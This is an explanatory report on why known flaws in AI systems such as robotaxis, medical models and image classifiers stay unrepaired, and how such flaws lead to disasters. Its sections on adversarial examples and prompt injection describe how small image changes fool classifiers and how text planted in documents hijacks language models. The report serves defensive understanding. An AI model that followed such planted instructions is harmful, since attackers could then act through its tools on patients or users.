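# Known but unfixed flaws in high-risk AI systems: how they lead to disasters and what can be done about them

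## What is a known unresolved flaw, and which AI systems are high-risk?

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater on a road in San Antonio, slowed down, but still drove into the water, which swept it into a creek. By mid-May, Waymo was preparing to carry passengers in the city again, although its engineers had not yet finished a permanent fix.

By then Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, could describe quite exactly what its cars did wrong. On faster roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026)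 reports that nobody was hurt and that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier that month.

A fault like this is a *known unresolved flaw*, a way of failing that someone responsible for the system knows about but that is still present in the system in use. AI systems that drive cars, read medical scans or help to run power grids can stay in service with such flaws. The reasons they stay in service, the ways this leads to deaths or large losses, and the possible remedies all involve organizations and law as well as engineering.

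### Flaws, hazards and exposure

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a *hazard* as a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not done so yet. A hazard comes between a flaw and an accident. In San Antonio, the flaw was the software's tendency to slow down and keep driving, and the hazard was a car losing control in floodwater. NHTSA also separated the two in its letter acknowledging the recall, which gives driving into standing water as the defect and loss of control as the consequence. The distinction matters because engineers can act on a hazard before anyone gets hurt.

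A *security vulnerability* is a flaw that somebody can trigger on purpose. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) cites an experiment in which a few small stickers on stop signs made advanced computer vision systems ignore the signs. Few of the recorded cases involve attackers, though. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found some degree of malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures, including a case of video game characters exploiting a bug. The count is old and depends on what people chose to report.

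*Exposure* is how often a system meets the conditions in which its flaw can cause harm. In 2025 Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. After one of them drove around a stopped school bus, NHTSA opened an investigation and cited the accumulated mileage as a reason to think that similar incidents had probably happened before. If a flaw appears on average once in ten million miles, a fleet covering two million miles a week would encounter it about every five weeks, while a motorist who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in a thousand years.

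The *operational design domain* is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as the places, weather and speeds for a car, or the kinds of patient and scanner for a medical program. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, addressed to a California regulator, records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger domain in November 2025, which included San Diego and Sacramento as additions. Waymo first responded to the flood by narrowing the domain, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of a flooded fast road.

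That measure lowers exposure but doesn't fix the flaw. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the chosen protective measures, in this case the chance that water rises on a fast road that neither the weather controls nor the map had ruled out. Some of it may have materialized. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

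### How a trained model differs from hand-written software

Conventional software consists of instructions that people wrote. A programmer who wants a car to stop at deep water writes a rule for that. If the car drives in anyway, a colleague can find the faulty line in the code, correct it and run the tests again, although this may be slow and expensive.

A trained model gets its behavior from data. Its makers start with a general mathematical form that contains a very large number of adjustable values. They feed it examples, such as photographs of roads with labels that mark the water, and measure how far its answers are from the labels. A procedure then adjusts all the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the answers are mostly right. The rule that the finished model follows is spread across these values and was not written by anyone, so nobody can point to the line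 that is wrong. Arnold and Toner write that it is often difficult or impossible to understand why these systems act as they do. Engineers can add examples of the failure and train the model again, but they can only find out by testing whether the failure is gone and whether other behavior has changed.

Real products mix both kinds of software, and outsiders can rarely tell which part failed. In the flood case, the car detected the water, so the fault seems to lie in what it did next. Another Waymo recall concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. That wording may only combine several incidents that had separate causes, but it is far less specific than identifying a faulty line of code.

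Sometimes the flaw lies in what the developers told the model to predict. Kroll and colleagues describe a US health care model that helped decide which patients should get extra care, using past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried explicitly about bias but did not see that the stand-in introduced it. Checking the program against its specification would not have exposed the problem, because the flaw was in the specification itself.

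Trained models also tend to fail on data unlike their training examples. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Arnold and Toner give the invented example of a skin cancer app that its developers train and test mainly on people in northern Europe. The app does very well there but misses cancers on dark skin once millions of Americans have downloaded it. Good test results offer little protection against distribution shift when the test cases come from the same population as the training cases.

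The stickers on the stop sign also illustrate why a known flaw can be hard to fix. Williams and Yampolskiy report that changing a single pixel can make an image classifier fail. They follow Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that classifiers rely on patterns that help identify the object but that people cannot see and small alterations destroy. A classifier can be trained not to use these patterns, but it then becomes less accurate. On this account, the weakness comes from patterns that also help make the classifier accurate, not from an engineer's oversight.

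The contrast with older technology has limits. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, industrial devices that continually re-estimated the behavior of the machinery they controlled. Such a controller could run smoothly for a long time and then suddenly begin to oscillate, because it had received too little information during the calm period to keep its estimates correct. Designers could not predict this because the problem appeared only when the device was running a real plant.

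### Four ways a flaw stays in use

A known flaw can remain in service for four different reasons, and they call for different responses.

*No repair is known.* This was true of the flood flaw in May 2026, when Waymo could steer its cars away from likely floods but had no finished software to make them stop. The sensitivity of image classifiers to tiny changes in an image is harder to fix, because the available countermeasure reduces accuracy.

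Some flaws remain because somebody postpones an available repair. A hospital might have the corrected version of a diagnostic model but keep using the old one until its staff can test the replacement. That may be prudent or negligent, depending on how long they wait and what the old version misses. Arnold and Toner noted that airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies still relied on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and thought that the models of 2020 could likewise be in use decades later.

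*The maker issues a repair that does not work.* Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones is a well-documented candidate. In April 2026 its staff reviewed six events in Phoenix in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote new software. It began to resume freeway trips on June 25 and had the update on every driverless vehicle by June 29.

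In November, CBS News reports, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from all the state's freeways. The agency cited three robotaxis that had entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101, and it pointed out that the latest incidents came after corrective actions for similar ones in May. Waymo then filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and said that the events had caused no reported collisions or injuries. Public documents do not settle whether the June software failed at the task its authors had in mind or whether the November closures presented the cars with something new. Either way, cars that had received a repair for driving into construction zones were driving into construction zones. (NHTSA is separately investigating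 whether an earlier Waymo repair, for passing stopped school buses, was adequate.)

*Some people know of the flaw, but the decision-makers do not.* The classic precedent did not involve AI. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold, and Kroll and colleagues stress that some people in the scattered teams at NASA and its contractors knew of that risk. They also cite a case from conventional software. Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and pointed regulators to the subsystem's good record in a military aircraft, but pilots did not learn of key differences between the two versions. Better engineering does little to fix such a flaw until someone with the authority to act learns of it.

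All four differ from cases in which nobody knew about the flaw. Williams and Yampolskiy cite work by Uesato and colleagues, who trained a learning system while deliberately searching for conditions that would make it fail. They found failures that random variation in training would have been extremely unlikely to reveal, and such failures can first appear in service. A better search is the main defense against unknown flaws, but a known flaw has already been found, so the outcome depends on what somebody decides to do about it.

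After a disaster, it is easy to misjudge whether a flaw was known. Kroll and colleagues argue that the risks behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger disaster were well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them. They are probably right about those cases. But investigators look for warnings after a disaster and usually find some, while nobody keeps a comparable list of warnings that no disaster followed. It seems fairer to call a flaw known only if someone responsible had specific information about that way of failing before the harm occurred.

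### What "high-risk" means

In ordinary use and in this report, unless stated otherwise, a high-risk AI system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cut them off from an essential service. A system can be high-risk without being defective. A program that reads medical scans is high-risk even if it has an excellent record, because its errors can harm patients.

In the EU's 2024 AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that it covers systems linked to products or safety components under existing EU product legislation, and systems put to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The website Tech Jack Solutions summarizes that list as including employment, biometrics, education and critical infrastructure. The Commission published draft guidance on which systems qualify in May 2026, and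 Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) identifies the underlying concern as risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Act's high-risk category covers threats to fundamental rights as well as physical danger, so a program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even though its errors injure nobody. But the category leaves out some physically dangerous systems. The amended text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that put systems on the market or into service in the Union, so it does not cover a robotaxi in San Antonio, even if the robotaxi is dangerous on flooded roads. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Act has its own definition of "safety component", and that the definitions in other EU product laws do not settle what counts as one.

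Engineers and legislators use "high-risk" differently because they have different purposes. Engineers want to know what a failure could do. Legislators need categories that companies can apply to their products before any failure occurs, and they are also concerned with harms from systems that work as intended. Leaseurope reports that the legal duties for high-risk systems will start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products.

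### The limits of the evidence

Most documented AI cases are single deaths, injuries or near misses. The Waymo incidents are typical of the less serious cases: an empty car ended up in a creek, and cars entered closed lanes with no reported collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The company told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution. An open investigation does not establish that a flaw caused the collision or that anyone knew of one.

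The large disasters on record mostly involve machinery or conventional software. None of Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima involved trained models. Neither did the 737 MAX or the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues argue that the lessons of such cases apply to AI because safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, incentives and equipment, whatever the components are made of. Their argument is persuasive for organizational failures, such as warnings that are not passed on and pressure to keep a schedule. It is less persuasive for repairs, because a trained model's behavior cannot be located and replaced the way a seal or a line of code can.

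The record is also uneven. Waymo supplies so many examples here partly because US rules require it to file public recall reports. A company without such a duty may have worse flaws that leave no public trace. Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The AI accidents in Arnold and Toner's brief that are on the scale of a regional blackout or a cloud of chlorine gas are fictional, as the two acknowledged. They wrote in 2021 that AI was still used mostly in lower-stakes settings such as newsfeeds and advertising. In July 2025, Waymo's driverless system passed 100 million miles on the road.

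## Why do known flaws in AI systems stay unrepaired?

In May 2026 Waymo could describe its flood flaw precisely but had not finished a repair. Developers of trained models are often in this position, for technical reasons that money alone does not always overcome. Other flaws can be repaired, but someone puts off the repair because testing, approval, downtime or new hardware costs too much.

### Rare situations and missing information

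Each kind of unusual situation on the road is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet keeps running into one or another. Engineers call this the *long tail*. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds and each turns up once in 100 million miles. A fleet covering two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would meet one of them about 20 times a week, but would record any particular kind only about once a year. Its maker would know that the cars mishandle odd situations, but would still have only one or two recordings of each kind to train on. That is too few for the training procedure to separate what matters in a scene, such as water on a flooded road, from incidental details, such as a red truck. Engineers can stage or simulate more examples, but only of situations they have thought of.

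Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave a version of this problem as his reason for releasing driverless software to customers one area at a time. On an April 2026 earnings call, he listed complex intersections, bad road markings and difficult weather as things to check locally first (transcript in Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Checking place by place is a sensible way to lower exposure, but it works best for situations that stay put, such as a confusing intersection, rather than those that can occur anywhere, such as a burst water main.

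Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, doubt that developers can eliminate such faults from a trained model. Critical conventional systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish so low a failure rate, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for trained models. They would rather assume that the model will fail and surround it with simpler components that catch the failures. They also see merit in the rival approach, which tries to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and examination.

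Retraining cannot fix some flaws because the model never receives the information it needs. If a camera delivers the same washed-out image whether or not a truck is standing in the glare, any program that works from that image alone must respond the same way in both cases, and retraining can only change that response. A car that brakes at every washed-out image will avoid the truck, but it will also brake many times when nothing is there, and the driver behind may not expect it. Fixing the flaw requires another sensor, a better camera or a rule that keeps the car off the road in such light. Tesla's crashes in low visibility raise the question of whether its cars need such a fix. Adding a guard does not necessarily help, because a guard that uses the same camera lacks the same information. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car that does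 not itself use AI to perceive other vehicles.

### Shortcuts and the side effects of retraining

Training reduces a model's error using any pattern that works in the training examples, including patterns unrelated to the task. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that leaves a small mark on the image. A model trained on these images can reach high accuracy by detecting the mark. At another hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody, the mark carries no information about illness, and the model's accuracy drops sharply.

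Engineers who discover the shortcut can blank out the mark, but the retrained model may rely on another easy pattern, such as whether the patient is lying in bed. To prevent this, they need images of very sick patients standing up and healthy ones in bed. The hospital has few of those, which is why the shortcut worked in the first place.

Retraining can also damage behavior that worked before, which engineers call a *regression*. Each adjustable value in the model contributes to many outputs, so a change that makes a car stop at deep water may also make it stop at wet asphalt it used to cross. Developers reduce this risk by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this protects only the behavior that the old examples cover. Researchers can measure these side effects most easily in image classifiers, where they have spent years trying to repair one well-known weakness.

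### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the model's answer flips, like the stop signs with stickers on them. Researchers measure the weakness as a worst-case error. Take an image x with the correct label y, and let an attacker add a change δ that shifts no pixel value by more than a bound ε. The model f fails on this image if

some δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y.

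*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An image therefore counts as a failure if one change fools the model, even if the model gets millions of other altered versions right. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes 8/255 as the standard bound on these changes. Image files usually store each color of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may shift each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the range.

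Researchers can't test every permitted change to an image, so they run a fixed set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This score is an upper limit, because a better attack might make the model misclassify more of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defenses, lowered one model's score from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% after a stronger attack.

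The table shows figures from RobustBench as of April 2026. The first three rows are for a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and the last row is for a harder dataset with 100 classes.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Defense published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best defense, ten classes | 93.68% | 73.71% |
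| Best defense, 100 classes (RobustBench) | 75.22% | 42.66% |

So an attacker who can make changes of this size can still defeat the best ten-class model on about one image in four.

Most of these defenses use *adversarial training*. At each training step, the developers alter images to fool the current model and then train it on them with the correct labels. This usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended models of the same or a similar design and found that the defended ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because there was no published figure for exactly the same one. Without those comparisons, the range is 4 to 14 points.

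On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Bunzel compared 30 defended models with their exact undefended counterparts. The defended models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate, which is about 85 more mistakes per 1,000 photographs. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since one of the 30 was slightly more accurate than its counterpart. But Bunzel's figures for the undefended models came from an older training recipe, even though a better one exists, so the true loss may be larger.

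A more recent defense, presented in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), also modestly lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the paper describes as "a common trade-off in adversarial training".

A company that makes a program for reading medical scans might reasonably refuse a repair that protects against attackers but causes more mistakes on ordinary scans. Few recorded incidents involve attackers, while the extra mistakes would affect patients every day. The loss of accuracy could, however, be quite different on medical scans than on holiday photographs. Refusing the repair is also harder to justify if somebody has a strong reason to attack the system.

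Adversarial training can also fail in a way that ordinary tests do not reveal. Some versions save computation by generating each altered image in a single step, but the model may then become resistant only to those images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a model trained this way, with a somewhat larger bound of 12/255, had 80.23% ordinary accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Developers who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have known that their repair had failed.

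### Prompt injection

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the model has to process all arrive in this one sequence. In *prompt injection*, somebody exploits this by placing text in a document, and the model follows that text as though it were an instruction.

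Databases once had a problem that looks similar, in which attackers entered commands into web forms and the database executed them. Programmers fixed it by keeping commands separate from the visitor's text, so that the database never treats that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. Developers can mark a document as data or train a model to give priority to their own instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model still processes everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. He concludes that prompt injection may "never be totally mitigated" as the database attacks were.

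Blocking suspicious phrases does not solve prompt injection either, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises organizations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, to limit what the system can do, and to consider not using a language model at all if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had just updated the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type for a user, after its own automated attacker found a new class of attacks. The company expects to keep working on the problem for years but is optimistic that finding and countering attacks quickly will reduce the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, another browser maker, had also warned that all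 AI-powered browsers are vulnerable.

OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, who can learn to recognize a scam but cannot repair a model. The objection seems fair. Still, OpenAI sells the affected product, so its admission that a complete fix is unlikely carries more weight than the same warning from a competitor.

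A browser assistant is not usually a high-risk system, but language models are also used for automated medical diagnosis, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), and there the consequences could be physical. David C's rule of thumb is to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If a hospital's model can only summarize records, the worst result is a false summary, which a doctor may not notice. If it can also change prescriptions, an attacker may be able to change them too.

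### Why available repairs wait

Even when a repair exists, it may take months to reach the system in use, partly because of testing. On the April call, Musk described "rigorous validation" as the limiting factor in the expansion of Tesla's robotaxi service. He was talking about new cities rather than repairs, and Tesla has an interest in sounding careful. But a retrained model needs similar validation, because any of its behavior may have changed. If every release requires a full round of tests, a company has good reason to combine several repairs into one release, leaving known flaws in place until that release is ready.

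Approval can take longer than testing. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk had expected full approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software in China around February or March 2026. In December 2026 he was still hoping for it. This approval was for entering a market, but a repair that needs a regulator's consent could face similar delays, leaving the old version in use.

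Downtime affects operators differently. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for about five weeks in May and June 2026 while it prepared new software, but it could still carry passengers on city streets. A hospital that depends on one scan-reading program, or a plant that runs around the clock, has no such fallback. (This is one reason why some industrial controllers run for years without available security patches.)

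A company that considers only its own finances may decide never to repair a known flaw. Suppose a system has five years of service left, the repair costs $50 million, and the company expects to pay $5 million a year in compensation for the flaw. Leaving the flaw unrepaired then saves the company $25 million, although the people it injures may lose far more than they receive. The company may also lose customers if it announces the flaw.

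Some companies respond to problems by denying them. Popchanovska and colleagues analyzed 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and added "Avoidance & Denial" to an existing list of responses because the list had no category for such responses. News articles rarely reveal what a company knew privately, so the category does not show how many companies denied a flaw they knew about.

### Tesla's Hardware 3

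Tesla once advertised on its website that all the cars it produced had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", according to *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Tesla Hardware Promises Were False*. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) still requires a driver to watch the road, while an "unsupervised" version would not. On a call on April 22, 2026, Musk said that cars with Hardware 3, an older set of computer and cameras, will never run the unsupervised version. This affects millions of cars from early 2019 through early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

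Musk's explanation was memory bandwidth, the amount of data that a chip can move between its memory and its processor each second. Hardware 3 has an eighth of the bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4. If the chip has to read the whole model each time it calculates what to do, then roughly

calculations per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ size of the model.

In a hypothetical example, a chip that moves 400 gigabytes a second can run a 10-gigabyte model 40 times a second, while a chip with an eighth of that bandwidth can run it only five times. At 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), a car with the slower chip travels six meters between calculations instead of 75 centimeters. The alternative is to run a much smaller model on the slower chip. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, promised Hardware 3 owners a distilled version of the current software, which generally means a smaller model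 trained to imitate a larger one.

The full repair requires a new computer and new cameras. Musk said that Tesla's service centers would be too slow and that the company would have to set up small factories in major cities. He gave no price. If each conversion cost $1,000, converting a million cars would cost $1 billion. On the same call, chief financial officer Vaibhav Taneja forecast more than $25 billion of capital spending in 2026 and negative free cash flow for the rest of the year. Tesla would therefore have to divide its money between the conversions and new factories.

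Owners were still waiting for details six months later, when Tesla skipped a question about Hardware 3 upgrades on its October earnings call, though it was among the five that shareholders most wanted answered (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk agreed that owners who had paid for the software could transfer it to a new car and get a discount. According to Teslarati, he did not give the size of the discount, a start date or eligibility rules. He also blamed the chip's lack of bandwidth on a bug in a part that another company had designed, and said the bandwidth gap was supposed to be threefold.

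Musk admitted that Tesla's Hardware 3 cars lack a capability, not that they are dangerous with an attentive driver. The case still matters for safety because it shows how hardware can block a software repair. Musk said in April that the next major software version would run on Hardware 4 and make the cars even safer. If he is right, Hardware 3 owners will miss at least part of that improvement unless Tesla can shrink the new software model or convert their cars.

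Tesla also had a commercial reason not to admit the limitation early. Mint's *Car owners are revolting over Tesla's self-driving promises*, a Wall Street Journal report, credits the promise of self-driving cars with keeping Tesla's stock near its all-time highs while its share of the electric-car market shrank. Owners have sued, alleging that the company misled them. But commercial interest can also favor a remedy. Part of Musk's pay depends on reaching 10 million active FSD customers, and Teslarati points out that a transfer program would keep Hardware 3 owners in that count when they buy a new car.

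### Would more capable models remove these flaws?

Some flaws do shrink as models grow. Two defended classifiers on RobustBench come from the same research project and used the same amount of extra synthetic training data. The larger reached 73.71% robust accuracy and the smaller 71.59%. The improvement since 2018 is much larger, almost 30 points, but it also reflects more data and better methods. As of April 2026, the leading defense was still one from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models to an old benchmark. Either way, the leaderboard covers specialized image classifiers, so it is weak evidence about the largest general-purpose models.

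A more capable model should also handle the long tail of rare situations better, because it can apply more of what it learned from similar situations and so needs fewer examples of each. How much this helps in practice is uncertain. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in November 2026, months after the company had updated its software for construction zones, but nobody has published a comparison that isolates the effect of a larger model. Larger and more varied training data should also stop models from relying on some shortcuts, but only if the data includes cases where the misleading pattern gives the wrong answer.

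Prompt injection has persisted through several generations of models. The Decoder traces it back at least to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and David C's argument does not depend on how capable the model is. Training against known attacks does make models harder to fool, but more capable models help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI builds its automated attacker from its own language models and expects it to improve as they do, and outside attackers can use better models too.

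A better model can extract more information from faint traces in an image or from what the camera recorded a second earlier, but it cannot recover information that no sensor picked up. Larger models also make the hardware problem worse, because they need more memory bandwidth than older machines have.

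## How does a known flaw turn into a disaster?

A known flaw can stay in a system for years without hurting anyone. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to explain what happens during those years and why they sometimes end in disaster. Their classic cases involve conventional machinery, so they are only precedents for AI. The researchers mostly agree that the last mistake before an accident explains little of why it happened. They disagree about what explains the rest, and therefore about what an organization should do about a flaw it has already found.

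### Incubation, complexity and layers of defense

The sociologist Barry Turner studied the public inquiries into three disasters, including the 1966 slide of a coal-waste tip onto a school in Aberfan, Wales. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) found that the organizations involved held rigid beliefs, were distracted by conspicuous side issues, and neglected complaints from outsiders. Three years before the Aberfan slide, a local council engineer had written to the coal board about the danger to the school.

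Turner called the time before a disaster its *incubation period*. During it, events depart from what people believe about the dangers, but each person sees only a few of the signs or explains them away. The signs accumulate until some event, such as heavy rain, sets off the disaster. The teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres* quote a later definition by Turner and Nick Pidgeon, in which a disaster results from the collapse of precautions that people had accepted as adequate. The slides add that some people know more about the risks than others, so a disaster does not surprise everyone. Turner's account therefore best explains flaws that some employees know about but the decision-makers do not. It explains less about cases like Waymo's flood flaw, which the company itself described to the regulator.

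In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties together make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see in time. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another so quickly that nobody can stop the process and think. Small failures then combine and spread before anyone understands them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power. A self-driving car can usually pull over, so it is loosely coupled most of the time, but it is very tightly coupled in the last two seconds before a collision.

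Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, duplicate checks, close attention to small failures, and leaving urgent decisions to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons and found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow. The dispute is hard to settle because a good record can come from good organization or from luck. For a known flaw, the Berkeley group's advice is more useful than Perrow's, because an organization that intends to keep the technology can still treat small failures as warnings.

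Someone can know about a flaw without foreseeing what it will combine with, so Perrow's account need not conflict with Kroll and colleagues' argument that the risks behind such disasters were well known beforehand.

James Reason, a British psychologist, distinguished between *active failures*, such as a pilot's slip, and *latent conditions*, weaknesses that designers and managers leave in a system long before anything goes wrong. In these terms, a known but unfixed flaw is a latent condition that somebody has noticed. Reason pictured each defense as a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident as what happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

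If three defenses each miss one danger in 100 and fail independently, all three will miss one in a million. But if they all use the same camera, they may all miss the same one in 100. Kroll and colleagues object in passing that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random, whereas risk depends on how the system is built. This is a little unfair to Reason, who traced many of the holes to management decisions. But it is a good objection to the one-in-a-million figure, because a single budget cut can weaken several defenses at once.

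### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people who know about a flaw come to accept it. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she calls it "the most well-recorded disaster ever".

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint against hot gas. On Challenger's last flight, the seals failed in a joint of the right booster. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to the joint's faulty design. Managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognize the flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk.

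From December 1982, NASA rated the shuttle's O-rings "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. NASA's rules allowed such a part to fly only with a waiver, according to the Presidential Commission. In 1985 engineers found erosion on a secondary ring after a flight, a sign that the primary seal had failed. NASA responded in July with a launch constraint, which barred flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. The project manager waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

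Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. The design allowed no erosion of the rings, so the first damage already broke the rules. Engineers studied it, thought they understood it and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and then the shuttle flew and came back. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the repeated fixes seemed to work. When worse erosion appeared, engineers compared it with the damage that earlier flights had survived rather than with the original rule. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

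The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the expected cold could freeze the rings and cause a disaster. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that company executives and NASA project managers rejected a delay. The engineers had too little data on cold launches to persuade them. In effect, they had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when a cautious organization would have demanded proof that it was safe.

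The Commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they had failed to tell senior officials or to act promptly. Vaughan rejects the idea of deliberate wrongdoing. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Better managers might have prevented the accident if the Commission is right, but Vaughan's account suggests that new managers would probably have gradually come to accept the flaw too.

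In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after falling foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept the strikes. Vaughan's *System Effects* reports that the Columbia investigators traced both accidents to the same features of NASA's organization. The repetition, 17 years after the first accident, supports her account, although it does not clear every individual of blame.

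Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expect a similar process with AI, in which people rely on a system more each time it works and severe failures may be too rare to correct that growing reliance. The paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements.

### Safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. To keep a system within safe limits, a controller, which may be a program, a driver, a company or a regulator, needs a correct picture of what the system is doing, an action that works, and timely feedback. An accident can therefore happen even when every component meets its specification, and checking the components one by one will not reveal the danger. Leveson criticizes both Perrow and the Berkeley group for confusing safety with reliability. A car that always follows a rule to delay braking is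 reliable but may not be safe.

An investigator who follows Reason looks for the defenses that failed, while one who follows Leveson asks who was supposed to keep the car from hitting people, what information they had, and how they would have learned that they were losing control. Leveson's approach covers more of the organization, but it can also produce a very long list of contributing causes with little guidance on which to fix first.

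### Exposure in a growing fleet

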